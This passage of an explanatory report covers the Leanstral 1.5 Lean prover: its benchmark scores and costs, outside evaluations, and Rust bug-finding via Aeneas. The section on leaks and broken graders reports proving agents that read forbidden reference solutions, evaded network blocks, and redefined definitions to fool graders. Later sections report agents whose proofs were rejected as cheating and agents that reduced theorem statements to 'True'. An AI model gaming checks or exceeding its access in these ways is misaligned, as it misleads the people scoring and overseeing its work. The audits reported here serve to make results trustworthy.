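Users of the Goedel and DeepSeek models typically sample many complete proofs and keep any that Lean accepts. AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time, and a trained model estimates which of the resulting goals are most worth pursuing. Most newer systems break a hard theorem into lemmas, so a failure wastes less work, because a lemma stays proved even if the system can't prove the next one.

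Closed systems had the best results. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports 637 PutnamBench problems solved by 22 December 2025, when the previous best on the leaderboard was 462 of 660. Two weeks later, more than two months before Leanstral appeared, Logical Intelligence had raised its total to 668, all but four of the problems.

Axiom Math tested its prover on the Putnam contest of December 2025, whose problems were too new to be in its training data. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other 4 in the following days. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. On PutnamBench, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 problems and AlphaProof solved 56.1%, according to *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* on Wizwand, a site that collects published results.

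General models were still well behind. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) lists a minimal agent built around Claude Opus 4.5 that solved 365 problems at an average cost of $12.60. This left room for a downloadable model that came close to the closed provers.

### Leanstral 1.5 on competition problems and algebra

In March, Mistral distinguished Leanstral from systems that concentrate on single maths problems. In July, it opened its announcement of Leanstral 1.5 with results on exactly such problems:

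| Benchmark | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | School-level problems up to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 100% of both the validation and test sets |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from the Putnam Competition | 587 (87.4%) |
| FATE-H | Graduate-level abstract algebra | 87% |
| FATE-X | PhD-level abstract algebra | 34% |

The miniF2F result is little help in ranking Leanstral, because a benchmark can't separate provers that all score close to 100%. Leang and colleagues cite an earlier system that had already reached 99.2%.

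The FATE results are more informative because the benchmark covers group, ring and module theory, which are closer to the mathematics in the Fermat project than most contest problems are. Mistral AI compares Leanstral 1.5 with Seed-Prover 1.5 at its high setting, AxProverBase, and a version of Goedel-Architect without guidance in ordinary language, and calls both FATE scores a new state of the art. Leanstral's score fell from 87% on the easier level to 34% on the harder one, which suggests that harder algebra was still a serious obstacle.

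On PutnamBench, Leanstral 1.5 solved 7 more problems than Seed-Prover 1.5. Mistral acknowledges that other provers rank higher, but says they either had natural-language guidance or cost far more to run. Aleph fit this description by July, having solved 81 more problems than Leanstral at many times the cost.

### More tokens, more proofs

Leanstral 1.5 had eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem. Mistral varied the number of tokens the model could use in each attempt, and the score rose steadily:

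| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved (pass@8) | Extra problems per doubling of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | |
| 200,000 | 244 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 493 | 107 |
| 4,000,000 | 587 | 47 |

Each doubling of the tokens per attempt solved about 31% of the remaining problems, both between 200,000 and a million tokens and between one million and four million. The gains in the last column, calculated from Mistral's figures, look smaller after a million tokens because fewer problems were left to solve. If that rate continued, eight million tokens per attempt would solve roughly 26 of the last 85. These figures show no sign of a ceiling, although the remaining problems might well be harder than the trend implies.

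This is quite different from the March model's results on FLTEval, where the score levelled off as the number of attempts rose to sixteen. The model and the tasks both changed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that longer attempts would help more than extra ones, since each new attempt starts without the lemmas proved in earlier ones.

Attempts longer than the recommended context of 200,000 tokens also depend on compaction. Of the 587 problems, 343 (58%) needed a token limit above 200,000. Training on tasks with several compactions may therefore account for much of the PutnamBench score, though Mistral hasn't published a run without it.

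The same table shows that Leanstral depends heavily on a large token budget. At 50,000 tokens it solved under 7% of the problems, even with eight attempts. Someone who stops it after a few minutes on a hard theorem will underestimate what it can do.

### What does a proof cost?

Mistral puts the cost of Leanstral 1.5 on PutnamBench at about $4 per problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5 and $54 to $68 for Aleph, but these figures measure different things.

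The $300 estimate for Seed-Prover is based on its budget of 10 H20-days per problem (the H20 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip). That is 240 chip-hours at about $1.25 each, which is a reasonable price. However, the budget is a maximum, while Leanstral's $4 is presumably an average, and a prover that stops when it finds a proof will usually use much less than its limit. Even if Seed-Prover used only a tenth of its budget on average, it would still cost more than seven times as much as Leanstral.

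The Aleph comparison has a different problem. The two prices match Logical Intelligence's averages for December 2025 and January 2026, when Aleph had solved 637 and 668 problems. Logical Intelligence reached all 672 in August 2026, at a total cost of $49,713.80. Multiplying each average by the number of problems gives a rough estimate of what the extra ones cost:

| PutnamBench problems solved by Aleph | Approximate cost of this group | Cost per problem |
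|---|---|---|
| First 637 | $34,400 | $54 |
| Next 31 | $11,000 | $360 |
| Last 4 | $4,300 | $1,100 |

The averages are rounded, so the last row is especially approximate, but the increase is very large. A few hard problems can account for much of a prover's total cost, and Leanstral stopped at 587, before most of the problems that were expensive for Aleph. A fair comparison would fix either the budget or the set of problems, and Mistral's figures do neither. Leanstral was very probably cheaper than Aleph on the problems that both could solve, but the ratio of the two averages overstates the difference.

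Leanstral's own price is also somewhat theoretical, because Mistral was offering the model free at the time. Eight attempts at four million tokens each could use 32 million tokens on one problem.

### Leaks, broken graders and other hazards

Budgets are only one reason to distrust a leaderboard. By 9 September 2026, several systems had solved every PutnamBench problem at wildly different costs. This table combines the standings in Lwin with Mistral's result for Leanstral 1.5:

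| System | Solved | Reported cost or budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI's agent with DeepSeek V4 | 672 | $0.17 on average |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT with Claude Opus 5 | 672 | $4.72 on average |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 on average |
| Aleph Prover | 672 | $74 on average, $1,468 at most |
| Goedel-Architect | 642 | $5.80 on average |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | About $4, with eight attempts |
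| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 H20-days |

These systems were not all tested on the same problems. Aleph found 28 problems whose Lean statements did not match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. A misstated theorem may be impossible to prove or far too easy, so correcting 28 statements can affect scores by more than the 7-problem gap between Leanstral and Seed-Prover. Depending on which version Mistral used, faults in the benchmark may have caused some of Leanstral's 85 failures.

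Lwin, of Astrio Labs, built FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, a scaffold that works with several coding agents, to make results of this kind easier to trust. One agent writes the proof in an isolated workspace. A separate session then recompiles the proof, without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and checks for a weakened statement or added assumptions. The scaffold accepts a proof only if the reviewed file has the same digital fingerprint as the submitted one, so it can't approve one version and score another.

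One trick it guards against is changing what a theorem means without changing its text. In Mathlib, `IsGreatest S a` means that `a` belongs to the set `S` and nothing in `S` is larger. If an agent redefines `IsGreatest` earlier in the file to mean only that `a` belongs to `S`, the theorem looks the same but becomes much easier to prove. A grader that compares only the theorem's text will miss this.

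In Lwin's early runs, agents with permission checks switched off got into a repository of reference solutions, despite a list of forbidden files in their settings. Others found copies elsewhere on the disk or downloaded public material. The resulting proofs were 99% to 100% similar to the reference proofs. Lwin then confined the agents with operating-system restrictions and blocked all network traffic except to the model provider. Numina-Lean-Agent still tried to reach public code-hosting sites 425 times, on 26 of 86 audited tasks. Those requests could have found solutions on an open connection, but nobody knows whether they would have.

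Errors can also lower a score without being visible in the final percentage. In Lwin's experiments, failed logins produced 229 records of failed proofs on which the model had done no work. A missing component made the grader reject five valid proofs, and in 5 of 97 cases the file on disk differed from the proof the agent had submitted.

Mistral's July announcement doesn't describe what Leanstral could access during its PutnamBench runs. That isn't evidence of a leak, and the smooth increase in its score with the token limit would be odd if the model were simply copying solutions. But a lead of 7 problems, about 1% of the benchmark, is too small to interpret without those details. Lwin's results also deserve some caution because they come from single runs of an unreleased scaffold, and isolating a model during a run can't show that it never saw the solutions in training.

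Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) provides a more uniform comparison, since an outside company runs the test and keeps its 100 problems private. The problems come from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. General models get search and Lean tools, 40 turns and no internet access. Vals AI still could not make every condition equal. Harmonic's service offers no way to turn off web search, and its Aristotle prover searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems. Aleph first scored 99 with a limit of $75 per problem, then 100 after its developer asked for a limit of $500, with the extra proof costing $113.

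Scaffolds matter at least as much. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% on ProofBench. According to Vals AI, it proved nearly everything it submitted, but usually ran out of turns before submitting anything. NEAR AI's agent, which used DeepSeek V4 with a shell and retries, solved all of PutnamBench. The two benchmarks have different problems, but difficulty alone can't explain so large a gap. Leanstral, which Vals AI does not list, might likewise score very differently in a scaffold that limits it to 40 turns than in one that lets it work for millions of tokens.

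### MAGENTA, a test by outsiders

The most detailed outside evidence on Leanstral 1.5 comes from MAGENTA, the system for competition problems that Leang and colleagues described in September 2026. MAGENTA starts from a problem in ordinary English, so it has to find the answer and write the Lean statement as well as prove it. Several models share the work:

1. A reasoning model solves the problem informally and commits to an answer.
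2. Goedel-Formaliser-32B writes a Lean statement claiming that this answer is correct.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as the statement judge, compares the statement with the original problem. If it rejects the statement, the formaliser tries again.
4. Leanstral 1.5 tries to prove an accepted statement, using the informal solution as a plan.
5. Lean and SafeVerify check the proof. If it fails, DeepSeek-V4-Flash decides whether Leanstral should repair the Lean code or the reasoning model should redo the mathematics.

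Leang and colleagues tested this pipeline on 93 problems from three American competitions: AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. It produced verified, correct answers to all 93 with each of four reasoning models. The smallest model, K2-Horizon-7B, answered 74.2% correctly on its own. Rewording the AIME 2026 problems lowered K2-Horizon-7B's unaided score from 80% to 70%, while MAGENTA's score stayed at 100%. This makes simple memorisation less likely, although the reworded problems had the same answers as the originals.

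The comparison with unaided models isn't quite fair, because each had one chance to answer while MAGENTA could revise its answer many times. Claude Opus 5 got 92 of the 93 right in a single try, so the benchmark leaves almost no room to show that verification improves on a strong model.

On IMO 2026, a harder test, MAGENTA solved all six problems with K2-Horizon-7B as the reasoner, after an average of 5.7 rounds of mathematical correction per problem. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the smallest reasoner with a perfect score. However, "7B" describes only the reasoner. The system also includes Leanstral, with 119 billion parameters, a formaliser with 32 billion and a DeepSeek model as judge.

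In the same experiment, when the researchers discarded Lean's feedback and had the system generate 8 to 16 independent proofs for each problem, it verified only one of the six. One reason is that a wrong answer leads to a false statement, which can't be proved however many times the system tries.

#### Leanstral against Codex

Leang and colleagues also replaced Leanstral with GPT-5.6-Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, and compared the two as provers on AIME 2026. Both eventually proved every statement, so the difference lies in the work they needed:

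| Measure | Leanstral 1.5 | GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with no failed external check | 42% | 17% |
| Reasoner tokens needed to solve every problem | About 60,000 | About 900,000 |
| Typical length of a verified proof | About 11,000 tokens | About 20,000 tokens |
| Calls inside the prover's own loop | About 300 for half the problems, up to 3,000 for all | Unknown |

An external check fails when a prover has finished its own repairs and submits a proof that still doesn't pass. Leanstral failed these checks less often than Codex, but it also did a lot of work before submitting. When the researchers counted that work, Codex had the lower total. Codex's internal steps aren't disclosed, so its true total could be much higher than the recorded one.

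As a result, the experiment can't show which prover uses less computation, but it does show that Leanstral can match a strong general model on competition statements of this difficulty. Leanstral may also be cheaper for users with their own hardware, because its hundreds of internal calls incur no charge per request. The sample is small, though, since AIME 2026 has only 30 problems. The figures may also be approximate or cover only some of the problems, because 42% of 30 isn't a whole number.

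Writing the formal statements was a bigger bottleneck than proving them. GPT-5.6-Sol produced an acceptable statement for every AIME 2026 problem within 6 calls, while the Goedel formaliser needed about 120. An open pipeline that uses Leanstral therefore has a good prover but a much less efficient formaliser than GPT-5.6-Sol.

#### Proofs of wrong answers

To see what the statement judge contributed, the researchers removed it and let the pipeline accept the first statement that Lean could read. On AIME 2026, the results were much worse:

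| | Problems with a verified proof | Verified and correct | Verified proofs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the judge | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Without the judge | 36.7% | 20.0% | 45.5% |

(Even with the judge, the pipeline solved only 63.3% here, probably because this test allowed it fewer attempts at writing each statement.)

A made-up example shows how Lean can accept a proof of a wrong answer. Suppose the problem asks for the number x with x + 1 = 0, and the reasoning model answers 7 instead of −1. If the formaliser declares x to be a natural number, the theorem has an easy proof:

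```lean
example (x : Nat) (h : x + 1 = 0) : x = 7 := by
  omega
```

No natural number satisfies the assumption `h`, and an impossible assumption implies anything. The proof is therefore valid, and Leanstral would be working correctly if it found it. The mistake is the use of `Nat` as the type.

The 45.5% comes from 11 verified proofs, of which 5 had a wrong answer. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The measure also compares only final answers, so a proof with the right answer but an unfaithful statement counts as correct. The main conclusion, that a better prover can't fix this problem, hardly depends on the exact rate.

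### The field in December 2026

Since Leanstral 1.5 appeared, general models have largely overtaken specialised provers on separate theorems. These are some of the ProofBench results of 29 October:

| System | Score | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% | $0.47 |
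| Aristotle | 86% | Not recorded |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 10% | $0.33 |

Mistral's own general model ranks near the bottom, so the company still has reason to train a specialist. But a user who wants one theorem proved and doesn't mind sending it to another company can now get a proof from a general model for less than a dollar. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs about a seventh of the $4 that Mistral could present as a bargain in July, although the two figures come from different sets of problems.

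The most difficult public tests now use theorems from research. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects results that mathematicians have already proved on paper but that usually have no Lean proof. The organisers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to prove most of them at launch. ByteDance's Seed Prover was first in an early version of the rankings, with 45 problems solved. A later version, which includes submissions up to at least mid-October, lists 264 for Axiom Prover and 262 for Humanfia.

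Humanfia's software has Claude and GPT models split a theorem into smaller statements and prove them in parallel. One of its submissions, a theorem about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces, started as 5,271 Lean files. The ranking depends on who chooses to submit and how much they spend, so it is better evidence of what AI can now formalise than of which system is best. The organisers also disadvantaged Aristotle by dropping problems it could solve with a single query.

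#### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest result is a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem behind FLTEval, which a team of Claude agents wrote between 7 and 17 August 2026. Mathematicians had expected the task to take years. The agents produced about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic used an internal general-purpose model that it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

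Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. It keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, which shows the agents how the results depend on one another and what they could prove next. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files to speed up compilation. Each theorem has a description in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it.

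According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally set priorities during the run, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

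The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from the Imperial College London project and another project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard explained in a blog post that they followed a 1995 account of the original Wiles and Taylor–Wiles argument rather than the Imperial project's more modern route.

The run used about six billion output tokens, or around 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. This is close to the token limit at which Leanstral 1.5 solved 244 PutnamBench problems. A single step in the Fermat proof may therefore have taken no more work than a contest problem, and much of the difficulty lay in choosing nearly 30,000 steps that fit together. Leanstral's published results contain little evidence about that skill. Anthropic also says the code is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib, so building a library from it would still take people a lot of work.

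AI systems now also formalise new mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day and published both proofs on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Willison quotes someone who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and formalised that proof too.

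### What a small open prover still offers

Leanstral can no longer compete with these systems on difficult problems, and its price advantage over closed models is mostly gone. It is still useful to people who need to keep their work private or need a model that won't change.

Open weights also make Leanstral useful as a component. Leang and colleagues could put it inside their pipeline and count every internal call, which they couldn't do with Codex. *AIProver* trained a new model from Leanstral. Both projects needed a prover that they could inspect or change, and it only had to be good enough, not the best.

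The more serious competition may come from other open models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge in MAGENTA, also has open weights, and NEAR AI's $0.17 average with DeepSeek V4 is far below Mistral's $4 for Leanstral. The two models don't appear to have been tested on the same problems and hardware, so it isn't clear which is cheaper to run on one's own server. Leanstral has the advantage of training in real Lean projects, but a team choosing an open prover today should compare it with a recent general model.

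## Can Leanstral verify ordinary software?

PutnamBench and FLTEval test mathematics, and Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 mainly for mathematics. Most programmers work in languages such as Python, Java, C or Rust, and Lean can't check their code directly. They can rewrite the program in Lean, or they can use a tool to translate the existing code into Lean and then prove theorems about the translation. In July, Mistral AI published one case study for each route. The first is a proof about the speed of a data structure, and the second is a search for bugs in Rust libraries. Both suggest that Leanstral can do useful work on small, self-contained pieces of code, but there is much less evidence about whole programs.

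### A speed limit for a balanced tree

A binary search tree holds one item at each node, with smaller items in the left subtree and larger ones in the right, so a program can find an item by following a single path down the tree. If the items arrive already sorted, a simple tree grows into one long chain, and a search may have to visit every item. An AVL tree prevents this by rearranging nodes after an insertion or deletion so that the heights of the two subtrees at every node differ by at most one.

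Leanstral 1.5 proved that insertion and deletion in an AVL tree take O(log n) time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Lean has no built-in measure of how long a function takes. If two functions always return the same results, Lean can prove them equal even if one is a thousand times slower. To prove anything about time, the programmer has to make the function return its own step count.

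Leanstral's proof uses a type called `TimeM` for this. Mistral doesn't specify whose version it used, but its description fits the one in *CSLib* (2026), a paper on a shared library of computer science in Lean. There, a `TimeM` value contains an ordinary result and a number of steps. When a program runs one computation and passes its result to another, `TimeM` adds the two step counts. The programmer marks each operation worth counting with `tick`. A timed version of `double` might look like this, in slightly simplified notation:

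```lean
def double : Nat → TimeM Nat
  | 0     => return 0
  | n + 1 => do
      tick 1
      let r ← double n
      return r + 2
```

This version takes n steps, one for each time the function calls itself. If the programmer forgot the line `tick 1`, Lean would accept a proof that the function takes no steps. The CSLib documentation warns that nothing checks that these annotations match the computation the code actually does. Mistral doesn't explain what counts as a step in its AVL tree, so the bound is hard to convert into seconds.

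For insertion into a tree of height h, Leanstral proved a bound of the form

```
steps ≤ 48 · h + c
```

where c is a constant. It then had to relate the height to the number of items, n. The usual argument asks how few nodes an AVL tree of height h can have. The smallest such tree has a root, one subtree of height h − 1 and one of height h − 2, so

```
N(h) = 1 + N(h − 1) + N(h − 2) > 2 · N(h − 2)
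```

Two extra levels therefore more than double the minimum number of nodes. Since N(1) = 1 and N(2) = 2, a tree with n nodes has a height of at most 2 · log₂ n + 1, and

```
steps ≤ 48 · (2 · log₂ n + 1) + c = 96 · log₂ n + 48 + c
```

which is O(log n). The exact recurrence gives better numbers. An AVL tree with a million items can have at most 28 levels, so an insertion takes at most 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps plus the constant.

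This mathematics is in many textbooks, but the proof was laborious. An insertion can unbalance the tree in several ways, and Leanstral had to add up the steps for every case while the counting was mixed in with the program's own branching. The run used more than 2.7 million tokens and went through 22 compactions. It is good evidence that Leanstral can keep a long proof on track after losing most of its earlier conversation many times, but it is only one example, and Mistral picked it. The time bound also doesn't show that insertion puts the item in the right place, which would need a separate theorem.

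### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

For the bug search, Mistral used Aeneas, a tool that Ho and Protzenko (2022), in *Aeneas*, introduced for verifying Rust programs. A companion program, Charon, first converts the Rust compiler's internal version of the code into a simpler form. Aeneas then converts that into *pure* functions, whose only effect is to return a result. Ordinary Rust functions often change data in place, as this one does:

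```rust
fn add_one(x: &mut u64) {
    *x = *x + 1;
}
```

The function returns nothing. It receives a reference to a 64-bit number and changes that number. The Lean translation looks roughly like this:

```lean
def add_one (x : U64) : Result U64 :=
  x + 1#u64
```

It takes the old number and returns the new one. `Result` has three cases: `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would panic (stop with an error), and `div` if it would run forever. The addition fails when the sum does not fit in 64 bits. A person can therefore prove that `add_one x` returns `ok` with x + 1 whenever x is below 2⁶⁴ − 1, and that it fails when x equals 2⁶⁴ − 1.

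This translation works because of Rust's ownership rules. While one part of a safe Rust program can change a value through a reference like `x`, the compiler prevents every other part from reading or changing it. It therefore makes no difference to other code whether the function changed the old number or produced a new one. In C, two pointers may refer to the same memory, and a proof has to account for that possibility repeatedly. According to an article on the Lean website, the developers of Aeneas chose Lean as a target partly because they could write their own proof automation for it.

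Aeneas can't translate all of Rust. The project's own documentation, from AeneasVerif, lists these limits:

- It doesn't support concurrent code, or `unsafe` code, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. The developers are working on both.
- It can't yet handle a `return` inside nested loops, or a `break` or `continue` that jumps to an outer loop.
- If the program calls outside code that Aeneas has no model for, someone has to write a Lean model of that code by hand. If the model is wrong, the proof is about a different program.

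Ho and Protzenko also exclude interior mutability, a Rust feature that lets code change data through a shared reference.

Real projects run into further problems. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe work on cryptographic code for Ethereum. Aeneas could not directly translate functions that were generic over many number types, so they rewrote one, `fold_matrix`, as a smaller function for 64-bit numbers only. They consider the two equivalent, but Lean checked only the smaller one. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* applies this method to part of Binder, a component of the Linux kernel. Charon's parsing logic needed no changes to process the code, including its `unsafe` blocks, but difficulties began with Aeneas.

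Programs in other languages need a different translator. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses AI agents to port C, C++, Go and Rust applications to Lean and checks each port against the original program. An agent can then write a faster version and prove that it agrees with the port, much as de Moura suggests. This covers more languages than Aeneas, but the user depends on the checks against the original program to catch an agent's mistakes in the port.

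### What were the 47 violations?

Mistral's bug search combined Aeneas and Leanstral 1.5 in an automated pipeline:

1. Aeneas translates a Rust repository into Lean.
2. Leanstral reads the code, infers what its author intended and writes properties that correct code should have.
3. Leanstral tries up to four times to prove each property.
4. If all four attempts fail, it tries up to four times to prove the property's negation.

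The last step is important because a failed proof is weak evidence of a bug. Leanstral may have missed the right argument. A proof of the negation shows that the translated code violates the property.

Across 57 repositories, the pipeline flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven (23%) pointed to genuine bugs, 5 of which had not been reported on GitHub. Mistral doesn't explain the other 36. If each flag came with a proof of the negation, as the description suggests, the prover correctly showed that those 36 properties were false, even though the code wasn't wrong.

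The most likely reason is that Leanstral misread the programmer's intention. For example, a function called `remove` might delete only the first copy of an item from a list. A reader might guess that the item never appears in the result, and Leanstral could disprove this with a list that contains the item twice. Another likely reason is a missing condition on the input. A function that averages a list may fail on an empty one, which does no harm if the rest of the program never passes it an empty list. Some functions also panic on purpose when they receive bad input, and a hand-written model of outside code may behave differently from the code itself.

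Specifications are easy to get wrong even when the task is much clearer than Leanstral's. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of small programming tasks in Lean, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Leanstral had to work out each function's purpose from code that might itself be faulty, so a high rate of false alarms isn't surprising.

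A developer using this pipeline would look at about four flags for each real bug, and nine for each new one. That is tolerable if every flag comes with a specific input, because the developer can run the original program on that input to check the flag. It would be more annoying if the developer had to find the counterexample in a long proof.

Mistral doesn't report how many properties Leanstral wrote, how many it proved or how many it could neither prove nor disprove. It also doesn't explain how it chose the repositories, and Aeneas's limits probably skewed the selection towards small libraries in safe Rust. Nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. The search would tend to miss bugs where the code is consistently wrong, because Leanstral may infer that the mistake is intended. If a billing function applies the wrong tax rate everywhere, the inferred property may well contain the same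 rate.

### An overflow at the largest number

Mistral describes one of the bugs in detail. It is in datrs' *varinteger*, a small Rust library that stores integers in a variable number of bytes, so that small numbers take up less space. Negative numbers are awkward in such a format because computers normally store them as bit patterns that look like enormous positive numbers. *Zigzag* encoding avoids this by alternating between positive and negative numbers:

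| Original number | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

As dominictarr, in *signed-varint*, explains for a similar JavaScript library, positive numbers become even and negative numbers become odd. To decode a number v, a program reverses this:

```
v even:  v / 2
v odd:   −(v + 1) / 2
```

For example, 3 decodes to −(3 + 1) / 2 = −2.

The largest unsigned 64-bit number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. It is odd, so it should decode to

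```
−((2⁶⁴ − 1) + 1) / 2 = −2⁶⁴ / 2 = −2⁶³
```

The answer, −2⁶³, fits in a signed 64-bit integer, but computing it causes an overflow because the intermediate value, 2⁶⁴, is one more than the largest unsigned 64-bit integer. In a debug build, Rust's overflow check crashes the program. In a release build, the sum wraps round to 0. If the rest of the function follows the usual formula, it returns 0 instead of −2⁶³, with no warning.

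The function could avoid the overflow by halving v first. With whole-number division, −(v / 2) − 1 gives the same answers for odd v. When v is 2⁶⁴ − 1, v / 2 is 2⁶³ − 1, and every step fits in 64 bits.

In the Lean translation, `value + 1` is the same kind of addition as in `add_one`, so it returns `fail` for exactly one input. That input disproves the property that decoding always succeeds.

### Would ordinary tests have missed it?

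Mistral describes the overflow as an edge case that "testing and fuzzing would typically miss". Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to look for failures. Mistral would be right if a fuzzer picked 64-bit numbers uniformly at random. Only one of 2⁶⁴ inputs triggers the bug, so finding it would take about 585 years on average at a billion tests a second.

Several programmers pointed out online soon after the announcement that testers rarely choose inputs this way. Careful testers try the largest possible value early, and many testing tools try such boundary values automatically. One of the programmers wrote a quick property test for the library, and it failed in less than a second. The test encoded a number, decoded the result and checked that it matched the original.

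However, the quick test found a different bug:

| | Leanstral's bug | The quick test's bug |
|---|---|---|
| Operation that overflows | Adding 1 | Multiplying |
| Where it happens | Decoding | Almost certainly encoding |
| Input | 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 2⁶² (4,611,686,018,427,387,904) |

The library encodes a positive number by doubling it. Doubling 2⁶² gives 2⁶³, which is one more than the largest signed 64-bit number. Doubling any larger number should also exceed that limit, so this bug affects half of all positive inputs, while the one Leanstral found affects a single value. Mistral doesn't say whether its pipeline found the more serious bug.

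The quick test may not have been able to reach the bug Leanstral found. The only number that encodes to 2⁶⁴ − 1 is −2⁶³, and if the encoder also doubles negative numbers as signed integers, it would overflow before the decoder ran. In that case, a tester would have to fix the encoder first or test the decoder separately.

So the quick test doesn't disprove Mistral's claim, but the claim is still hard to defend. Testing the decoder directly on its largest input would have exposed the bug immediately, and an OpenAI employee reported that an AI model found it just by reading the source code. Fuzzing could easily miss the bug in a release build, where the function returns a wrong answer without crashing, because fuzzers detect only visible failures such as crashes, as Klaus and colleagues note. A test that compared the answer with the correct one would still catch it.

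Leanstral did find the bug without anyone telling it which inputs to try, which is useful for a neglected library. But the main advantage of proof over testing is that a successful proof shows a property holds for every input. A count of the properties Leanstral proved across the 57 repositories would therefore have been better evidence than this overflow.

### From functions to repositories

Mistral's case studies cover one data structure and individual properties of Rust code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build whole verified repositories. Its benchmark has 43 Lean projects adapted from real software in Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq, with 2,705 specifications in total. Each project comes with definitions, specifications, and the names and types of the required functions. In the main test, the agent has 90 minutes to write the functions and prove that they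 meet every specification. In a second test, it receives the functions and only writes the proofs.

| Agent | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. The unproved specifications were concentrated in a few difficult projects, where many specifications depended on the same missing insight. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left. If the unproved specifications had been scattered at random, hardly any project of average size, about 63 specifications, would have been complete.

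That missing insight was usually an *invariant*, a fact that stays true as a program runs. In a bank ledger, for example, the total might stay the same after every transfer. Once an agent finds and proves the right invariant, it can use it in many later proofs. In the median completed project, such helper theorems made up more than 70% of the lines of proof. For the other agents, specifications that needed no helpers passed 83.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for those that needed a chain of four or more. The category with the highest failure rate, 47.1%, was claims that an output accounts for all the relevant inputs, which an agent can't prove by examining one function call at a time.

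Stronger and weaker agents failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave no proof for about 78% of the specifications they failed to prove, and they were often still writing when time ran out. The best agent tried more of the hard specifications. A third of its failures came from code that didn't build, and the graders rejected another 14% as cheating.

Agents sometimes proved more when they could choose the code. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, and proved all 250 of them. With the original algorithms, the same agents proved 201. The new code was correct but less efficient, and the specifications didn't require efficiency. A company that asks an agent for verified code may also get inefficient code unless it specifies how fast the code must be.

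Vero also lets agents challenge the benchmark. An agent can submit a Lean proof that no program could satisfy a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the supplied code is wrong. During development, these challenges exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The process resembles the final step in Mistral's bug search, except that in Vero a person then corrects the specification. Neither method can detect a specification that a program could satisfy but that describes the wrong behavior.

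These results are from models that their developers have since replaced, and later agents have handled much larger projects. *CompCert4Lean*, the port of a verified C compiler from Rocq, started from about 149,000 lines of Rocq, and its agents proved all 4,908 required statements. However, Lean can accept a badly wrong translation. Before the main proof work began, the first audit found that the agents had reduced the statements of 1,091 theorems to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the files had still compiled.

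The finished port made further work easier. In *CompCert4Lean*, GPT-6-astra had 24 hours of working time to improve the Lean compiler and another 24 to improve the Rocq original, keeping the correctness theorem intact in both. On 29 small programs, code from the improved Lean compiler ran 11.7% faster than code from the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% for the improved Rocq version. The agent fully built and checked 106 variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq. There was only one run of each, and the two compilers weren't identical at the start, so Lean may explain only part of the difference.

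### Where verified code is already in use

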